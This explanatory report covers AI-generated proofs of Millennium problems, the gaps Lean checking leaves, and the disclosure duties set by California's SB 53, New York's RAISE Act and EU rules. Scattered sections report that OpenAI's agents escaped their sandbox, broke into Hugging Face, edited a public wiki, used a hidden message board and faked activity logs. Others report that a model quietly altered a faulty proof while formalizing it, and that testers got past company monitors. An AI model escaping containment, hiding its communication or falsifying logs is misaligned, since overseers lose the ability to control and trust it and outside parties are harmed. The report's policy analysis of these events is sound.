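Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces of nature, and its predictions match experiments very closely. The Yang–Mills problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense without any approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed a proof of only the first half, existence.

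### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI had been more open with an earlier result. On 8 September it said it had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's model found that they do, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. According to OpenAI's announcement, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

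OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, this meant people no longer had to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Who deserved the credit remained in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of building on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the work. It said anonymised data from the two men's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check whether it had.

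### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from accepted axioms or from theorems it has already checked. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add extra axioms, so reviewers also check that the finished code contains neither. Anyone with the code can repeat the check.

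The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code means what its author intended, as the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out. The kernel also does not check the accompanying paper, and an AI model may change the argument when it translates a paper into Lean.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues showed how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might think the original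 argument was sound.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. One concerns an intermediate result about derivatives, which measure how fast a function changes. According to the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. The other concerns an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, for which the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

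Bastounis and colleagues accepted that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they did not say the paper was wrong. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the Lean code does not verify the proof in the paper. Mathematicians often reuse intermediate results from papers, so an error in one could spread even if the final theorem is true.

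Hansen's group published its findings 28 days after OpenAI's announcement. The group could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had released both. Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

### The open letter and the advisory group

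Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported 25 signatories, while Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) later reported 27, all Fields Medal winners. The signatories argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies were announcing solutions too quickly to write them up properly or cite earlier work.

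OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members. One member, Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. AGMAI can advise any AI company but has no power over its decisions.

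AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies did produce important results this way, AGMAI wanted them to publish the results as soon as possible and help pay for the work of understanding them.

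### 722 manuscripts at once

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the model had used an average of about three hours of computing per solution, according to Zvi. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model |
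| Repositories that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| The prompts for each result | Made public at least part of its standard prompt |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Gave ten summaries |
| The time and estimated cost for each result | Gave estimates of the computing power used |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for many results, but not all |
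| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number attempted |

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI published its prompts. Zvi quotes an instruction to "present a full solution" even if a problem was open, so at least part of the standard prompt was public. He adds that most results came from that prompt but a few did not, and his quotations do not show that OpenAI published the other prompts.

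The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's main request. The accusation is partly unfair because OpenAI had reported solving more than 100 open problems before AGMAI gave any advice. OpenAI could not undo that work, but it could have stopped testing more problems.

The association also objected to the release of more than 700 files at once, which it called "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). A mathematician who needed a month to check each manuscript would take 60 years to check them all. Many of the papers were also hard to read.

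OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of errors. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI's openness let other mathematicians look for more errors and choose which results were worth their time, though it did not prevent the errors in these three.

### Five physicists and a secret text

OpenAI's model produced its Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI said it delayed release until the Lean version was finished because the proof was so long and complex. The Lean version was finished on 16 October, and OpenAI announced the result ten days later, along with others in mathematics and computer science.

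OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. OpenAI left the release of the physics material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof.

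Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and writes a physics blog, objected that OpenAI had published its claim without the means of testing it. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, he complained that the announcement did not even explain what OpenAI meant by "existence". He also pointed out that only one member of the committee, Arthur Jaffe, was an expert in constructing such theories rigorously.

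The day before the announcement, AGMAI had advised against this kind of arrangement. According to Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group said that choosing in advance who gets a result leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. After the announcement, it called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details.

The committee may also have had an academic reason to wait. Smartmania reports that the committee wanted to write its own account first, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says that members of the expert groups would get credit for what they wrote. A head start would help them get that credit, but there is no direct evidence that this motive influenced the decision.

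OpenAI handled its computer-science result differently. It claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and released the model's output straight away. The public could read the argument while Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis, examined it with Ryan Williams of MIT. All three stressed that their involvement did not certify the result.

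On 10 November the Yang–Mills committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. It still withheld the text, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Keeping the text secret achieved very little by then, because within hours other groups were using AI agents to write similar documents from the code, according to Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

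### Why the committee changed its mind

On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement and 77 days after the model produced the proof. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) defended a short, fixed delay. The group had wanted a policy they could apply to anyone who sent them an important claim, and the review had found two faults. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory, and the text did not properly credit earlier work. Mint traces the method to Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University who developed it in the 1980s.

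These faults support expert review more strongly than they support secrecy, because outsiders might have found them too, as Hansen's group found the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Douglas and colleagues compared their delay to the few days that moderators hold submissions to arXiv, the website where physicists post papers. But arXiv does not announce a paper's conclusions during moderation. If OpenAI had also withheld its claim until the committee finished, any error or exaggeration in it would have misled nobody in the meantime.

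The committee accepted part of the criticism. It concluded that the group that applies a policy on delays should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss the question openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, the committee will publish what it receives without delay.

### Whether the proof does what OpenAI said

Outsiders still disagree about the result. The dispute is largely about what counts as proving that the theory exists.

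Mathematicians can try to build such a theory by approximating it on a grid of points and making the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but mathematicians may still know little about that limit. A commenter on Woit's blog warned that someone could go through a complicated construction and end up with a theory in which particles do not interact.

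The official statement of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, therefore excludes existence of this weak kind, unless a proof also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap (the absence of massless particles). In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit wrote that OpenAI had proved the kind of existence that the statement excludes, and he did not change his mind when the full text came out.

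The committee reached a more favourable conclusion. After finding OpenAI's theorem too weak, it wrote stronger tests of whether the theory was Yang–Mills, and the proof passed them. Nobody claims that the proof establishes the mass gap, so the dispute is about whether those tests show enough about the limit without a proof of the gap.

Jaffe and Witten wrote the problem, so their judgement carries some weight. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Witten had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, since he was a member of AGMAI, which had opposed the secrecy. But he spoke before the text was public, and in his quoted remarks he did not address Woit's point about the exclusion.

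OpenAI's wider claims have less support. The company said it had also constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles and forces. Woit had suspected that this was a simpler theory without a Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. When he saw the text, he found no Higgs field in it and called OpenAI's description fraudulent. The committee has not endorsed this part of the work. Readers of the claim had been unable to find out for a month what it omitted.

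### The Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release included a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. OpenAI's model showed only that none lie within a strip some distance from that line, so the result is not a proof of the hypothesis.

Alpöge claims a proof of the full result, made with an unreleased Claude and reportedly verified in Lean. The hypothesis is short, and Lean's library Mathlib already contained a definition of it, so a mistake in the theorem's formal statement is less likely than in the Yang–Mills case. As with Navier–Stokes, formal verification does not show that every step in the written argument is correct.

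The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. It therefore cannot award a prize for the Riemann proof before 2028. Mathematicians can study the proof in the meantime without access to the model that helped produce it.

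## What disclosure laws require companies to reveal

OpenAI and its committee of physicists could decide when to publish the Yang–Mills proof because no law required them to publish it. Some laws do require developers to disclose certain safety information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own law in 2026, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025.

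### What California requires

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047. Amendments to SB 53 had cut its largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

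*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends starting with a light law, because a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them publish evidence that lawmakers can use later. Two of the report's 13 writers have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, one Anthropic and the other the state agency that receives companies' reports.

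*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces the danger, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. The company writes the framework itself but must follow it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

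The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. For a model above the computing threshold, a company would now break the law by publishing its safety results late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

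SB 53 does not require a company to reveal a model's size, design or training data, so OpenAI could still leave those out, as it did with GPT-4. Companies may also remove passages from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

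Two kinds of report go only to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

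These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot use it to obtain them. From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and only large developers face one. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban matters a good deal to outsiders who have to rely on a company's own statements about its unreleased models.

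In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that this was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

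### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as SB 53, according to Kwon and Casper, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies the law covers. RAISE applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It has no whistleblower protections, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes.

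Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Its law, SB 315, requires annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor could compare what a company says with its internal records. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to make that comparison.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet them. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and, when it puts such a model on the market, gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results. The report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier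 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework; report with each release | Safety framework; report with each release | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
| What only officials get | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Full safety framework; full model reports; incident reports |
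| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California can. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

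The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, so officials could examine the model directly instead of relying on a company's summary.

### Why most duties begin at release

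Legislators borrowed much of this approach from product-safety law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that the danger comes mainly from customers using it. Rules that apply at release are also easy to enforce because officials can see a release happen. A model that a company uses internally may go from experiment to everyday tool without any event that officials can see.

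The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban companies from deploying a model if they did not cooperate, but it weakens this power by defining deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, without officials finding out.

SB 53 and RAISE define deployment as making a model available to a third party. SB 53 excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to about 50 partners, since the partners used it to find flaws in their own software. Using Model 2 for Anthropic's own coding and research was not deployment, so the company did not have to publish a transparency report on it.

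Both state laws try to cover internal use. A company's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work.

Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more each day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, though the company can fairly call each change minor. The company decides which changes are big enough to require new disclosures. Under the EU's code, a company should update its report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools, but the company judges whether its earlier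 safety argument still holds.

California and New York officials receive summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that lets officials independently check a summary's accuracy. EU officials mostly get the general safety framework for a model that a company never puts on the market, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on sale.

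Kwon and Casper suggest deciding whether the rules cover a model by how a company uses it. A model could qualify if the company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company to report this. Another option is to apply the rules once the total computing power used to run a model passes a set threshold. That would be easier to check, but might cover some harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A rule that is too broad could also burden ordinary research.

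The paper warned in January 2026 that these laws would barely cover activity such as training unreleased research models. Four months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions while the company was training such models.

### A proposal for disclosing internal models

Charnock and colleagues listed what companies should reveal about models they use for "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the systems on which they build new models. The list covers models that are also sold to customers, because a model can have much more access and freedom inside the company than a customer's copy does.

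| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing power they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Tell regulators or auditors first and publish after a short delay; give relative figures |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals learn how the company works | Publish a broad summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
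| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models and has tested that monitoring | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid it | Describe safety training publicly, but send details of safeguards through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour | It may have to reveal weak procedures | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

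They suggest that a company unable to answer every question start with four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safety measures it has in place, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

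The security objection applies to only part of the list. It is serious for monitoring systems, because describing one can help someone evade it. But a company can say that a human reviews half of the changes to its training systems without telling an attacker how to get in. Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely.

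Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because a short delay in disclosure protects a product launch but not a research method that a company hopes to use for years. Charnock and colleagues would let companies give such details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. They also worry that companies might race to automate their own research if they saw a rival shift computing power towards automation.

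They concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody else can check, but think it has little incentive to do so because its published framework leaves a record that regulators can later use against it. That record helps only if the facts come out. A company can also misreport without meaning to. For example, a report based on what OpenAI's incident leaders knew in early July would have left out the agents' message board.

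### Three cases under the rules

The table shows what the laws require companies to reveal about a model kept internal for months, the Hugging Face attack, and a company's unpublished paper on job losses. RAISE section numbers follow Kwon and Casper. The table applies RAISE to the attack as if the law had already been in force.

| Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept internal for months | Not to the public; Cal OES gets risk summaries (22757.12(d)) | Not to the public; officials get risk summaries (1422(b)(1)) | Not to the public; AI Office gets the general framework (Commitment 1), and a model report only at market release (Commitment 7) |
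| Hugging Face attack | No, according to the state (22757.11(d)) | Probably not (1422(c)(1)) | Probably, but only to officials (Commitment 9) |
| Withheld paper on job losses | No (22757.11(c)) | No (1421(a)) | No (Articles 53 and 55) |

#### A model kept internal

California officials may learn very little about a model that a company uses only internally. The company has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but SB 53 does not require the summary to name each model or give the date when staff began using it. Officials at Cal OES could therefore read every summary and still not know how long a company used a model before releasing it.

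A company can bind itself to disclose more than the law otherwise requires. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a promise in a framework to publish reports on internal models would be enforceable. The company could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain it.

The EU's AI Act may cover models that companies use only internally, even though it focuses on AI placed on the market. The Act treats a system as "put into service" when its developer supplies it for its own use, and one of the Act's recitals extends this to a general-purpose model built into such a system. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover a company using AI to speed up its commercial development, but the limits of these rules remain untested.

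#### The Hugging Face attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. These include theft of or tampering with a model's weights and a developer's loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported harm of these kinds from the attack.

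The remaining kind is harder to judge. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to produce that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

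METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception, but it published this finding 16 days after Snow spoke. A lawyer could still argue that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's answer is therefore reasonable but not obviously right, and it partly depended on facts that only OpenAI had at the time.

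Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German wiki either. Nobody outside the companies and the state can tell whether a company reported any other incident in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

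The EU's code covers "serious cybersecurity breaches" throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the wiki suggests that the European rules cover more, though they did not make the episode public.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that might get round another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it probably would not include the wiki, where agents edited a public site without taking anything confidential, or the message board inside OpenAI.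 The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, covers monitoring but not who should be told the results.

Ziosi wants California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A rule could do this by covering near misses, such as an agent that gets onto the internet without permission but harms nobody. Cal OES would then receive many more reports, some trivial, and would need staff who could tell which ones mattered. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

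Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress, but its annual audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to examine the company's safeguards. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

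#### A paper on job losses

None of these laws would make a company publish research on unemployment. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision. The loss of a million jobs would not by itself meet that definition. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious harm to society as a whole, but the duty to assess a model's risks does not require a company to publish every study its employees write.

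A company might still break SB 53 by making a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, but that rule does not cover misleading statements about jobs.

### Outside evaluators

Companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine their internal models. In 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for what Charnock and colleagues call the first comparison of internal risks across companies. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. After OpenAI and Anthropic shared unreleased versions of their safeguards with British and American government testers, the testers found ways round them.

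These evaluators can learn things that no current state report would contain. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and evaluators help with that problem too. But the company decides whether to invite them and what they may see, as OpenAI did when it excluded May 2026 from METR's investigation. A law like Illinois's could make companies admit auditors, but companies would still decide what the auditors see unless the law also gave auditors a right to the records they ask for.

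In September 2026 Wiener and two other state lawmakers asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks. They said an agreement would be quicker than legislation but should not replace it.

### Employees' freedom to speak

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's report is wrong. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give whoever reports one a monthly update on what they are doing about it.

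If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. This demanding standard should make companies more careful about dismissing someone who has complained.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice agents using a message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. An economist whose employer refused to publish a paper on job losses would have no violation to report, because the refusal would not break the law.

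SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press, even if what they say is true, so it does not reduce the risk taken by the two dozen people who spoke to Mills for Axios. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for more protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted anonymous channels to company boards, regulators and independent experts, and they wanted companies not to punish people who went public after those channels failed.

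A reasonable argument for sending employees to officials first is that someone who goes to a newspaper might reveal how to attack a system. The argument is weaker if the officials have no power to act on a report or tell the public about it. California's attorney general can pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature anonymised information each year about the reports received, which should show whether employees are using the channel.

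## Whether democratic oversight needs public knowledge

In California, state officials can read reports on unreleased models that voters cannot obtain. If the officials are honest and understand what they read, voters may not need the reports. People who want companies to publish more usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. People should be able to judge decisions that could seriously affect them.
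2. They cannot judge a decision without knowing the main facts about it.
3. Developers of frontier models make such decisions, and often only they know the facts.
4. Developers should therefore publish the facts.

Even if the public has a stake in frontier AI, people may not need to see the evidence themselves, because they could let someone they trust learn the facts and judge on their behalf. Patients do this when they take a drug that a regulator has approved.

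### Which secrets people can accept

The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. A company can answer that it is not a government and that people who dislike its product need not buy it. That answer is good for most trade secrets but weaker when a model can harm people who never bought anything, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

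The philosopher Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but some secrets do not, in a passage that Lee quotes in *Bok*. Lee also records her view that people need some control over what others know of their identity, plans, actions and property. A company's research involves plans and property, so her view gives developers some support. But she did not think even individuals should have full control over secrets that could injure others, and she warned that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse", according to Kirkus Reviews.

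In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test applies to the rule, so the action itself may stay secret. In its example, police cannot announce the date of a planned raid on the mafia, but they can openly defend a rule of keeping such dates secret.

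A developer could likewise announce that it withholds details of software flaws until someone fixes them, and most users would probably agree. But it would be hard to announce that it withholds bad news to keep voters from demanding regulation, because the announcement would lead them to demand it.

Kant's examples also show a weakness in the test. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce a harsh rule without endangering his plans, and a company with no serious competitors could admit to hiding bad news and carry on. The test is more useful if we also ask whether the people affected would accept the rule.

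Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who judged actions by their consequences, took nearly the opposite view. He thought an action could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, for instance because others would copy it, and that people should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. A developer who followed Sidgwick would hide both a dangerous result and the fact that it was hiding something. There is a case for this, since Flerov learned much from American physicists' silence. But if the developer misjudged the danger, nobody could correct the mistake.

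American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. According to the encyclopedia, this is defensible if people have publicly discussed the permitted reasons for refusing and there are checks on how agencies apply them. AI companies could likewise keep some facts secret but publish their rules for deciding which.

### Mistakes that outsiders catch

Disclosure can also improve safety. In 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The publication Transformer suggested that outside experts might have noticed.

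*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives a reason to expect outsiders to be especially useful for safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a model's safety than about its abilities, because they get frequent, objective feedback on whether it completes tasks but much less on whether it is safe. If developers tend to be too optimistic, outsiders will correct more mistakes about safety than about ability.

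This argument supports giving outsiders access, but the outsiders could be a few experts who promise confidentiality. The case for publishing is that nobody knows in advance who will find a mistake. OpenAI had not chosen Hansen's group, which found the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, or the two researchers who found the German wiki by searching the internet.

### Laws written without the facts

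Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. They nevertheless agreed on a plan for disclosure in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They feared that public ignorance could lead to "clueless laws", or to no law when one was needed. They also wrote that it would be incompatible with a republic for only companies and a few senior officials to know about very powerful AI.

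They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

- When a company first sees a major new capability in a model, the public learns that the model has it but not how the company achieved it. A government institute could announce this without naming the company.
- Companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies publish their arguments for why their models, including internal ones, will not cause a catastrophe. They may remove sensitive passages and do not need a regulator's approval.
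- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

California has since adopted a version of the last measure and part of the third. Requiring companies to tell the public promptly about a new capability in an internal model would do the most to shorten the disclosure lag, but no state does this. The requirement would also have practical problems, because each company's own safety plan would define a major capability, and competitors could often guess which of the few frontier developers an announcement was about.

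Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about regulation, so their plan is hard to dismiss as a first step towards one side's preferred law. Either side can write bad rules if it lacks information. California, for example, said its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues also argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that better reporting would let policymakers write more targeted rules.

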